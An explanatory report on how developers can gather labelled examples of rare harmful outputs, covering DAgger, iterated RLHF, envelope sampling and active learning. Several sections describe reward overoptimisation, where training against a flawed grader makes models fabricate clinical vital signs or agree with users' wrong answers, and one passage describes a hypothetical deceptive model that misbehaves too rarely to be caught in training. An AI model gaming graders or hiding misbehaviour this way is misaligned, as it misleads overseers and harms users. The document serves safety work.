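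Language models already train with log loss, which weakens the theoretical case for DAgger. But a small model may be unable to match a large one exactly, let alone a person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that without an exact match, no efficient algorithm can reduce the compounding of errors beyond a certain limit. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a language model's own mistakes are worth collecting.

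### Experiments with language-model agents

Recent experiments suggest that they are, at least for long tasks. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models (the students) to fix software bugs by copying a larger one (the teacher). Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The researchers recorded what the teacher would have done at every turn. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs, the student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% when it only copied the teacher's own successful runs. The student with 8 billion solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

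They also measured how far the smaller student's word choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With ordinary copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this pattern if the teacher's runs left out situations that the student gets into.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student begin each task and switched to the expert at a random turn. This gave a relative improvement over ordinary imitation learning of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

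In both experiments the expert was another model, which can correct thousands of runs cheaply. Having people correct that many would be expensive. In *Memento No More* (2025), people only write hints about the mistakes they see after each round, and a model given those hints produces the corrected examples.

### Rounds of preference labels

Much of the feedback on assistants comes from people comparing answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As the assistant changes, its answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. The scores then become unreliable, and the assistant can raise them without getting better, which researchers call overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF collects new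 comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrains the reward model before training the assistant again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely stop after one round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of 1,000 instructions each, using a small language model and a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a constant-sized sample, which supports DAgger's rule of keeping all the data. Most methods gained less after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, unlike people, so rounds with human labellers may do worse.

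*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent account from a company, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare answers and rewrite poor ones, then retrained the reward models and, after them, the chat model. In one test, people mildly provoked the characters to see whether they would break their instructions. The share of answers that broke them fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, although it rose from 17.9% to 22.2% at version 5. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell only from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions. Many things changed between versions, so these figures can't show how much the labels contributed.

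One of their comparisons isolates the value of fresh data. They trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, the fresh prompts raised depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the old ones. Engagement is a commercial goal and a weak measure of harm, but the result fits the reasoning behind DAgger.

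Version 12 was overoptimised. Its answers beat the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% of those scored by the one trained on internal traffic. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

### Training on accepted answers

A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on the answers that the judges accepted. Suppose the base rate is 5% and the judges catch 90% of bad answers while accepting all the good ones. Of every 1,000 answers, they accept 950 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 0.52% of the accepted set is bad. A model that reproduced the accepted set perfectly would have that base rate, but real models copy less exactly. A failure mode that the judges always miss would become slightly more common, because removing other bad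 answers increases its share of the set.

The model would have given most accepted answers anyway, so it learns little from them. Nie and colleagues get more from each prompt by generating several answers, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the best one if it passes a threshold. They rebuild this set from the latest traffic for every version of the model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that, within five generations, repeatedly fine-tuning a small model on selected outputs from its earlier versions more than doubled the number of planning tasks it solved.

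The filter has to check more than whether a run reached the right result. Lauffer and colleagues found that training a student on its own runs could make it significantly worse, even when they kept only runs whose code passed every test. In some of the successful runs, the student got stuck in long loops, reading the same files repeatedly, and training on these runs taught it to loop. They removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row, and in runs that mixed student and expert actions, they trained only on the expert's part.

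### Retraining a filter on what it passed

The same cycle can improve a filter. At a base rate of 5%, the example filter, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, passes about 9.46 million answers a day, of which 50,000 are bad. A random 10,000 of the passed answers would contain about 53 bad ones, all of them misses that developers can retrain the filter on. If the retrained filter caught 90% of such misses, the next 10,000 would contain about 5. The yield can therefore fall much faster for a filter than for a model that improves gradually.

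If judges label only what passed the filter, they never see the 95,000 acceptable answers that it wrongly flags each day, so nothing corrects those errors. A random sample of 10,000 from all traffic, taken before the filter acts, would contain about 50 misses, 95 false alarms and 450 correct flags. It would contain nearly as many misses as a sample of what passed, and it would also include false alarms, so it is usually the better sample while the harm is common. If the developer can only sample what passed, it should keep the older positives in the training data so that the filter still catches similar outputs after retraining.

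A filter also needs retraining because the model whose outputs it judges changes. Nie and colleagues report figures for reward models, which, like filters, learn to judge a model's outputs. Their reward models agreed with annotators on 56–62% of comparisons in the next batch of static conversations, where guessing would give 50%. After retraining with that batch, agreement on it rose to 72–74%, with little or no loss on older batches.

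### Why random sampling suits a common harm

A random sample contains each failure mode in proportion to how often it occurs. If one mode accounts for 60% of the bad answers and another for 2%, a sample with 500 bad answers will include about 300 of the first and 10 of the second. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes that users see most often. The developer also doesn't need to use weights to correct for uneven selection, which a stratified sample would require.

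The labels also measure the base rate and test the current filter. With 500 positives, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer should score the current filter on each new batch before adding the batch to the training data, because testing a filter on data it was trained on overstates its performance. The developer can also keep a fixed test set that never enters training, to detect old mistakes that return. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), a paper on an image-recognition system, describes this practice.

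When one answer in 20 is bad, saving labels rarely justifies giving up this kind of passive sampling, which also measures how common bad answers are. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises passive sampling as an inefficient use of labels, and selecting answers by score can find more bad ones for the same number of labels.

### How quickly the positives run out

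Each successful round lowers the base rate, so the developer finds fewer bad outputs in the next one. If the developer labels 10,000 outputs in every round and each round of training halves the base rate, they will find about half as many bad outputs each time.

| Halvings so far | Base rate | Positives in 10,000 labels | Labels per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 500 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 250 | 40 |
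| 2 | 1.25% | 125 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 63 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 31 | 320 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 16 | 640 |
| 6 | 0.08% | 8 | 1,280 |

The seven rounds use 70,000 labels and yield about 990 positives, half of them in the first round. If a judge needs two minutes per answer, finding one positive takes 40 minutes in the first round and about 43 hours in the last.

Halving the rate each round is an optimistic assumption. In Meta's test, the rate fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, an average cut of about 22% per version. At that pace, the example assistant would need 16 or 17 rounds to get from 5% to 0.08%. Slower progress keeps positives plentiful for longer, but only because users keep receiving more bad answers.

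If the developer can only ever collect 10,000 labels, it must divide them among the rounds. Five rounds of 2,000 would find about 100, 50, 25, 13 and 6 positives, or 194 in total, compared with 500 from a single round. But the positives from later rounds would show how the improved model fails, which the 500 from the original model can't. A sensible compromise is to use most of the labels in the first two or three rounds.

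### Signs that the method is running out

The developer will first lose the ability to tell whether a round worked. A fall from 500 positives to 250 is clearly a real change, but a fall from 16 to 8 could easily be chance, so a round that halved the harm may look the same as one that did nothing.

Mistakes by the judges also begin to outnumber the real positives. If the judges wrongly call 0.1% of acceptable answers bad, each round contains about 10 false positives. These make up 2% of the apparent positives in the first round and more than half after six halvings. By then there are few apparent positives, so reading them all a second time takes little work, and it will show how many are real. WeVisOne-VL reviews errors this way, correcting the label where the annotation was wrong and keeping the example where the model was wrong.

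Another sign is that the model improves on the kind of examples it received as feedback but hardly at all elsewhere. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of targeted training on a model that reads heart traces, choosing new data based on its latest errors. Its average accuracy on four outside question-answering tests rose from 34.6% to 56.0%, but the gains shrank as correction continued. The most useful data also changed, from more examples of the categories the model was weak on to contrasts between categories it confused.

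*RePair* (2026), which applies a similar loop to matching images with captions, attributes its shrinking gains to the remaining errors becoming rarer and harder. It suggests stopping when a round's improvement falls below a set threshold. That is a reasonable rule for when to stop collecting random labels, but meeting it doesn't show that the harm is under control. After six halvings, the example assistant still gives about 7,800 bad answers a day, and failure modes too rare to appear in any of the samples may not have improved at all.

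## When bad outputs are too rare for the model's own outputs to teach much

Random labels stop being useful for training well before the positives run out, because the few that remain have to cover every failure mode.

### Positives per failure mode

Suppose a harm has K equally common failure modes that a classifier has to learn separately. Then n random labels at a base rate of p find np/K examples of each mode on average. For the example assistant, with 10,000 labels and 20 modes, the numbers are:

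| Base rate | Positives | Examples per mode | Modes with no example | Labels needed to see every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 0 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | nearly all 20 | 7.2 million |

The last column comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random cards a person must buy to complete a set. For K equally common cards, the average is K(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K), or about 72 for 20 cards. Dividing 72 by the base rate gives the number of labels.

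One example of each mode is still very little to train on. Getting 25 of each would take 500,000 labels at a base rate of 0.1%.

Some failure modes are rarer than others, and so even harder to find. If the base rate is 0.1% and one mode accounts for 1% of the bad answers, that mode occurs in 1 answer in 100,000. The judges would have to read 100,000 answers to expect one example of it, and they would also find about 99 examples of other modes. A classifier trained on these examples could do well on a test drawn from the same sample and still miss the rare mode every time.

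Robotics has the same difficulty. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs, so collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs. The paper addresses the measurement problem with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to language models.

### How weak the training signal becomes

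The rarity of bad outputs also limits what the model can learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Each answer gives a noisy estimate of which direction the parameters should move.

Suppose the reward is zero unless some event occurs, such as a correct solution to a hard puzzle, and the event has probability e. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer is then at most √e. For any direction in which the parameters could move, this ratio is the average contribution of an answer in that direction divided by the root mean square of the contributions.

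The proof is short. Let m be the average contribution when the event occurs, and s the average squared contribution when it occurs. All other answers contribute zero, so the overall average is em and the overall average square is es. The ratio is therefore

|em| / √(es) = √e × |m| / √s ≤ √e

The last step holds because an average is never larger than the root mean square.

Averaging over N answers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about √N, so reaching a ratio of one takes at least about 1/e answers, where e is the event's probability. That is 1,000 answers for an event with probability 0.1%, and 100,000 for one with probability 1 in 100,000. The ratio for a batch is at most about the square root of the number of events in it, so a batch with 100 events can reach a ratio of about 10. Making the reward larger doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

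Song and colleagues wrote the lemma for rare successes, but we can safely infer that it also applies to rare harms, because the proof requires only that the reward is zero outside the event. A reward of −1 for bad answers and zero for all others meets that condition. The lemma covers only the start of training, when the answers still come from the original model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, shows the problem more directly. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the group produces no update. With N answers and a probability p that each is bad, this happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N, a formula that Song and colleagues give for a slightly different setting. If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad, a group of 16 has a 0.16% chance (1 − 0.9999^16)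 of containing a bad one, so only about one group in 625 teaches the model anything about the harm. At a rate of 5%, more than half of the groups would.

The reward usually covers other qualities, such as helpfulness, so the remaining 624 groups still change the model. Those changes may make the harm more or less common by accident.

Song and colleagues' remedy for weak rewards is written criticism. On a path-finding puzzle that their small model solved 3.4% of the time, training on rewards alone raised its success rate to 38.5%. The rate reached 90.5% when the model also learned to predict a larger model's critiques of its attempts. With success so rare, critiques could explain what went wrong in nearly every answer. The same method fails when harm is rare, because most critiques would be of acceptable answers and would contain no information about harms that didn't occur.

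### How training can make a rare flaw common

A flaw too rare to find can still become a serious problem if the developer later trains the model against a grader, because the grader may give the flawed answers higher scores.

In the standard theory, training against a score multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the grader scores bad answers higher than good ones by a margin γ, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^(βγ).

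| βγ | Bad answers, starting from 0.1% | Bad answers, starting from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.055% |
| 7 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |

A hundredfold difference in rarity gives little protection, because the rarer flaw needs only 4.6 more units of βγ (the natural logarithm of 100) to reach the same level as the more common one.

A random sample taken before training is unlikely to reveal this, because it will probably contain no flawed answers, and the grader agrees with the judges on every answer it does contain.

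### Envelope sampling

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs a developer should label when bad outputs are this rare. Trusted judges label n outputs, and the developer uses the labels to correct the grader, then trains the model against the corrected grader. Developers usually label samples from the current model. The paper proposes an alternative called envelope sampling.

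The main theorem on label counts covers a deliberately simple case. The model has one good output and K equally likely bad ones, whose probabilities sum to ε. The grader overrates every bad output by the same margin, and a label corrects the grader only for the exact output that received it. Overlooking even one bad output can then do serious damage. If ε is 0.1%, K is 20 and βγ is 10, a single overlooked output grows from 1 in 20,000 of the model's outputs to about 52%.

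The judges therefore have to label all K bad outputs, which is the coupon collector's problem again. This takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels with own samples and K log K with envelope sampling, so own samples need about 1/ε times as many. By the theorem, no way of choosing the outputs can do fundamentally better than envelope sampling. For 20 modes with a combined rate of 0.1%, about 120,000 own samples are enough to find them all with 95% confidence, while the bound for envelope sampling is about 250.

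The method samples outputs that training could make likely. The developer doesn't yet know what the corrected grader will be, but assumes it will stay fairly close to the current one. For each output, the method finds the highest probability the output could reach after training against any grader within that range. These maxima form an envelope over the possible trained models, and the developer samples outputs in proportion to them.

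The calculation needs only one probability for each output. Let s be the probability of the output under a copy of the model trained against the uncorrected grader. The output's weight in the envelope is

s / (s + (1 − s) e^(−βσ))

where σ is the most that a correction could plausibly raise this output's score relative to the others. If βσ is 5, an output with s = 50% has a weight of 0.99, and one with s = 1% has a weight of 0.60. The copy writes the first output 50 times as often as the second, but the judges would see it less than twice as often.

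The developer trains the copy, draws outputs from it and keeps some of them, with a higher chance of keeping those the copy was unlikely to write. The judges label these outputs, and the developer then trains the original model against the corrected grader.

Discarding outputs in this way can require an enormous number of draws. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' simulations, the expected number for each output kept ranged from about 1 to more than 10^45. Their second version trains the model to produce envelope samples directly, by adding a bonus for outputs to which the copy assigns low probability. It worked in small simulations, but they have not yet shown that it works at scale on language models.

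The theory makes two strong assumptions. Training must change the probabilities exactly as the formula says, and both the true reward and the corrected grader must be close to the current grader. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't check how close the true reward is.

### Two experiments with a flawed grader

The first experiment comes close to the simple case. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it had a factual note to help, so before training it was wrong just 3.1% of the time. The grader was the same model with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Training against this grader raised the error rate to 6.4% at β = 1, 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8.

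At β = 4, correcting the grader with 256 labels on the model's own samples reduced the error only from 37.7% to 33.5%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers that the grader had not overrated. With 256 envelope labels, half of which were on wrong answers, the error dropped to 2.1%, lower than before any training. The test had 58 questions with two answers each, so there were 116 possible labels. Collecting them all took about 450 draws from the envelope, or more than 14,000 from the model itself. That is about 32 times as many, almost exactly 1 divided by the 3.1% error rate, as the theorem predicts.

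The experiment shares the theorem's main assumptions, so the match is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. The researchers calculated the effect of training from the formula instead of training any models, and a label on one question never corrected the grader on another.

The second experiment is more realistic. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking to patients, and a grader scored the notes for completeness. The grader gave credit for documented vital signs, including invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other made-up figures, and the grader gave it full marks.

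OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra labelled only eight notes for each method, in place of doctors, and a related model used those labels to rewrite the grader's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against each corrected grader and repeated everything three times.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
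| Grader corrected with own samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Grader corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. The gap was also much smaller when the researchers kept one pair of corrected graders and repeated only the training, twice. Severe fabrication then appeared in 15 of 128 notes with own samples and 10 of 128 with envelope samples.

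The rewritten grading instructions also show that the model's own samples were of some use. In the one pair the paper prints, the version based on own samples already warned against inventing vital signs when the doctor had called them normal. But it usually only limited the credit for such a note, while the version based on envelope samples gave any note with fabricated vital signs a zero. Both versions generalised from eight notes to a rule for all notes, which the theorem assumes can't happen. The factor of 1/ε is therefore best read as the disadvantage of own samples when nothing generalises.

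A developer may be able to skip the envelope calculation and simply label outputs from the copy trained against the uncorrected grader. After a shorter training run on the clinical task, this method left severe fabrication in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for labeling the model's own outputs. On the trivia questions, it did somewhat worse than envelope sampling, with an error of 4.8% after 256 labels. It failed in a simulation where the grader overrated four flaws by different amounts. The copy kept producing the most overrated flaw, so the labels corrected only that one. In the same simulation, 64 envelope labels removed nearly all the damage.

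For most developers, labelling the copy's outputs is probably the right place to start. Iterated RLHF does something similar over several rounds, but a developer who uses a throwaway copy finds the flaw before users do.

### When a few bad answers are tolerable

The model's own outputs can still teach it enough about a rare harm if each instance does little damage and the developer can correct the model afterwards. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this case in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

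Under that condition, the developer doesn't have to anticipate unusual inputs. The model may handle them badly at first, but its mistakes enter the training data and later versions improve. Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to at most the order of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from a given one. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. As with DAgger, the proofs don't cover neural networks, and Christiano argues only informally that a similar bound should hold for them.

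The target is of little use unless ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small. If the developer retrains the example assistant every week, users receive 70 million answers between updates. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 700 of those answers are bad. That number may be acceptable if the bad answers contain invented citations, but not if they contain workable poison instructions.

Users also keep receiving bad answers while the developer waits for random labels to find them. If the judges label 10,000 of one day's 10 million answers, they read one in every thousand, so for each bad answer they find, users have received about 1,000, whatever the base rate. Collecting 25 examples of one failure mode this way means letting it happen about 25,000 times. A developer who wouldn't accept that needs another source of examples.

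The reasoning behind the low-stakes case no longer works when a single mistake can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which assumes that all mistakes are recoverable. They study a learner that can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

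Daniel Ziegler, who led work on this problem at the research group Redwood Research, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that high stakes remain a problem even with a perfect training signal, because a model could behave well on everything developers see in training and then fail in use. He gave the example of a deceptive model that misbehaves at random, so rarely that it will probably never do so in training but almost certainly will in deployment. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 million would have about a 10% chance of failing during 10 million training samples. It would fail about once every ten days if it served the example assistant's users.

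Low-stakes harms can still matter. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. The model's own samples can correct a rare harm only if the judges recognise it when they see it.

### When one failure mode teaches another

K in np/K should count only failure modes that have to be learned separately. If one general rule, such as "the note must not contain facts missing from the transcript", covers all 20 modes, the effective K is 1. The ten positives expected at a base rate of 0.1% may then be enough to write or learn the rule. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer still expects only 0.1 positives, so generalisation can't help until someone finds an example.

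The evidence on how far failure modes generalise is mixed. A capable language model wrote a broad rule against fabrication from just eight clinical notes, though it could also draw on what it had already learned about such notes. Redwood trained a classifier to stop a story-writing model from introducing injuries, using examples that people had written to fool the classifier. Ziegler told Filan that the classifier became more robust against the kinds of attack in its training data, but had probably improved little against some other kinds.

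A developer can test this by leaving out each failure mode in turn, training the classifier on the others, and measuring its recall on the one left out. If recall stays high, the modes can share examples and K is smaller than it seemed. The test can't cover modes that nobody has found yet, so a good result is only suggestive about those.

### When a grader can read everything

Judges can read 10,000 answers, but a grader can read all 10 million and pass on the suspicious ones. Take the grader used earlier to measure base rates, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and suppose the judges label a random 10,000 of the answers it flags. With 20 failure modes, that gives:

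| Base rate | Flags that are right | Positives in 10,000 flagged answers | Examples per mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 9,000 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 1,500 | 76 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 18 | 0.9 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the grader lets the judges find about 1,500 positives instead of 10, which gives them dozens of examples of an average failure mode.

At 1 in 100,000, the grader increases the yield 180 times, from 0.1 positives to 18, still less than one per mode. It flags 90 bad answers a day among about 50,000 acceptable ones, so finding all 90 would take five times the budget. If the grader's false positive rate were 0.05%, as in the earlier stratified sample, the judges could read every flag within the budget and find all 90, or 4.5 per mode. Each additional day of traffic would then add about 90 positives for about 5,000 more labels.

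If developers skipped the judges and used the grader's flags directly as penalties in training, the model would receive more than five false penalties for every true one at a base rate of 0.1%. At 1 in 100,000, it would receive about 550 false penalties for every true one, and training would mostly teach it to avoid whatever the grader wrongly flags. For example, if the grader flags laboratory safety advice as instructions for making poison, the model will learn to stop giving safety advice.

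Generating more answers also doesn't fix a grader's blind spots. The grader that gave full marks to invented vital signs would have done the same for a million such notes. If a grader misses some failure modes completely, judges will never see them among the flagged answers, however many they read. The developer should therefore reserve some labels for answers the grader didn't flag, although at these rates judges will seldom find a bad one.

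### Deciding where to get examples

A developer can choose a source of examples by working through these steps:

1. If one bad answer could do serious and irreversible harm, produce examples before release. Use random samples of the model's answers only to measure the base rate.
2. If the model is going to train against a grader, label outputs from a copy already trained against that grader, however rare the flaw is now.
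3. For other harms, calculate np/K, counting only failure modes that don't teach one another. If the result is about 20 or more, label the model's own samples in rounds.
4. If it is lower, have a grader screen the traffic and replace p with the share of its flags that are right. If the result now reaches about 20, label flagged answers.
5. If it still falls short, select answers more cleverly or produce bad examples deliberately.

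The figure of 20 is a rough planning number. To check it on real data, the developer can train the filter on half of the training positives, then on all of them, and measure recall on held-out positives both times. If recall is much higher the second time, the filter needs more examples. When the modes differ in frequency, the calculation should replace p/K with the rate of the rarest mode the developer needs to catch.

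The example assistant has 20 separate failure modes. At a base rate of 5%, its own samples give 25 examples of each, which is enough. At 0.1%, they give half an example of each on average, but screening with the grader raises that to 76. At 1 in 100,000, even the screened answers give fewer than one example of each, so the developer has to either find a better way to select answers or make the examples. If the harm is workable poison instructions, the developer should make the examples before release anyway.

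## Choosing which existing outputs to label

Active learning improves the flags as the judges label more answers, whereas a grader that screens traffic works from a fixed definition, so its flags don't improve. The developer trains a classifier on the labels collected so far, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled answers, has the judges label a selected batch, and retrains the classifier with the new labels included. For the example assistant, the pool might be one day's 10 million answers. The rule for selecting each batch affects what the judges find.

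### Five selection rules

| Rule | Answers the judges label | What they mostly find |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Those the classifier rates most likely to be bad | More cases of known failure modes, and confident false alarms |
| Closest to the threshold | Those with scores near 0.5 | Borderline cases, good and bad |
| Disagreement | Those on which several classifiers differ | Cases that the labels so far don't settle |
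| Diversity | A spread over the whole pool | Acceptable answers, if the harm is rare |
| Similarity | Those most like known positives | Variants of known positives |

Researchers use the term "uncertainty sampling" for selection near the threshold. Developers measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

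*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared several rules on a very rare class: pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning. About 1 in 300,000 of the 38 billion pairs qualifies. Each method got 232,100 labels, filled in from existing data. Random sampling found one positive. Taking the pairs with the most similar embeddings, without any retraining, found 16,422. Uncertainty sampling found 87,594, and the highest-score rule found 103,181.

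The rule that found the most positives didn't produce the best classifier. On the Quora task, the two retrained rules tied at about 32% average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall). On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, the highest-score rule found 757 positives and reached 15.1% average precision, while uncertainty sampling found 742 and reached 20.1%. The choice of negatives probably explains the difference. When Mussmann and colleagues trained on the same number of Quora positives but randomly chosen negatives, average precision was only 19.0%.

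Coleman, Chou and colleagues found the same pattern in images in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020). They took 450 categories, each making up 0.11% to 0.20% of 640,000 pictures, and started the classifier with 5 positives and 95 negatives. After 2,000 labels per category, the highest-score rule had found 74.5% of the positives and uncertainty sampling 57.2%, yet the resulting classifiers were about equally good. It therefore makes sense to select the highest-scoring outputs while positives are scarce, then move towards outputs scoring near the threshold once there are enough positives.

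The paper's main proposal, SEALS, reduces the computation needed to score the pool. It scores only the nearest neighbours of labelled examples, and adds the neighbours of each newly labelled example. On the 450 categories, it scored less than 7% of the pool and gave almost the same results as scoring all of it. On 10 billion images, a round of uncertainty sampling took seconds on one machine instead of minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores.

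SEALS did worse on concepts whose examples are scattered, such as "electric blue" or "meal", than on concepts whose examples are close together, such as "monster truck". The examples of a harm with 20 unrelated failure modes are probably scattered too, so the developer would need a known positive near each mode. The highest-score rule also did poorly on the 10 billion images, which Coleman and colleagues attribute to near-duplicates. An assistant that answers the same question thousands of times would also produce near-duplicates, which would cause the same problem.

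One remedy is to cluster the pool first. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, remove duplicates, have a language model review one advertisement from each cluster, and apply its verdict to the rest. Another is to build variety into the selection rule. Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, start with a few known rare examples Q and choose the batch A that maximises

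f(A) + f(Q) − f(A ∪ Q)

where f measures how much ground a set covers. The total is large when A covers the same ground as Q. Because f has diminishing returns, a near-duplicate adds little. On rare classes of images, this beat existing rules by roughly 5% to 18%.

### The cold start

Most of these rules need a working classifier or at least one known positive, and at a low base rate the developer may have neither, which is known as the cold start problem. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a first batch of 10,000 randomly chosen answers will most likely contain no positives. A classifier trained on a batch without positives learns nothing about the harm, and the answers it is uncertain about are unusual but acceptable ones.

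*Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) measured the effect during work on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Attenberg and Provost took a set of pages on one topic and removed positives until there was one for every 10,000 negatives. At that rate, neither random sampling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive in 10,000 labels. In their other tests, a committee of classifiers weighted to favour the rare class mostly had the same trouble as uncertainty sampling.

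Uncertainty sampling can fail even when the developer has some positives to start with. Suppose the first training set is half positives and half negatives, and the classifier's scores are accurate for that mixture. Answers that score 0.5 are then equally common among bad and acceptable answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the share of bad answers at that score in the pool is the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, a batch of 2,000 answers scoring near 0.5 will contain about two positives, no more than a random batch would. Answers in the pool with an even chance of being bad score about 0.999.

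Mussmann and colleagues saw this happen when they started from an artificially balanced set. Nearly all the pairs the model was uncertain about were negatives, and the first rounds added very few positives. Later rounds corrected the problem, and the final classifier was about as good as the one built from their usual starting set. But they had 232,100 labels to use, and a developer with 10,000 might run out before later rounds could correct the problem.

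The highest-score rule is safer at the start because it uses only the order of the scores. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2021), a classifier started with one example of each of 25 rare traffic signs. For one sign, 16 of the 20 top-scoring images were correct, although every score was below 0.1. Labelling the 50 top-scoring images per sign found an average of 22 new examples in the first round, while random selection and a form of uncertainty sampling each found fewer than five. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so a classifier will probably learn less from one example of a harmful answer.

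In *Learning on the Border*, Ertekin, Huang and colleagues (2007) argue that active learning can solve class imbalance because the examples it selects are more balanced than the pool. That can be true once the classifier ranks positives well. They also save computation by searching a small random subset of the pool for each batch, but this fails for very rare classes because, as Mussmann and colleagues point out, such a subset is unlikely to contain any uncertain examples.

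### Searching instead of labelling

People can get around the cold start by searching for positives themselves, which Attenberg and Provost call guided learning (*Why label when you can search?*, 2010). They tested this on six text collections with 20 to 200 negatives per positive. A simulated searcher who supplied equal numbers of positives and negatives beat active learning by a wide margin.

Finding an example can cost more than labelling one. On a collection of newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling were equally valuable when finding an example cost about as much as eight labels. At that cost, the best plan was to search first and switch to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought little improvement. In practice, outsourced workers could find several hundred objectionable web pages, each costing about twice as much as a label.

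At eight labels per positive, the developer of the example assistant could get 100 positives with 800 labels. Random sampling would need 2,000 labels for the same number at a base rate of 5%, 100,000 at 0.1%, and 10 million at 1 in 100,000. The number of labels needed per positive would probably rise as the obvious cases ran out, and at the lowest base rate a day's traffic contains only 100 positives.

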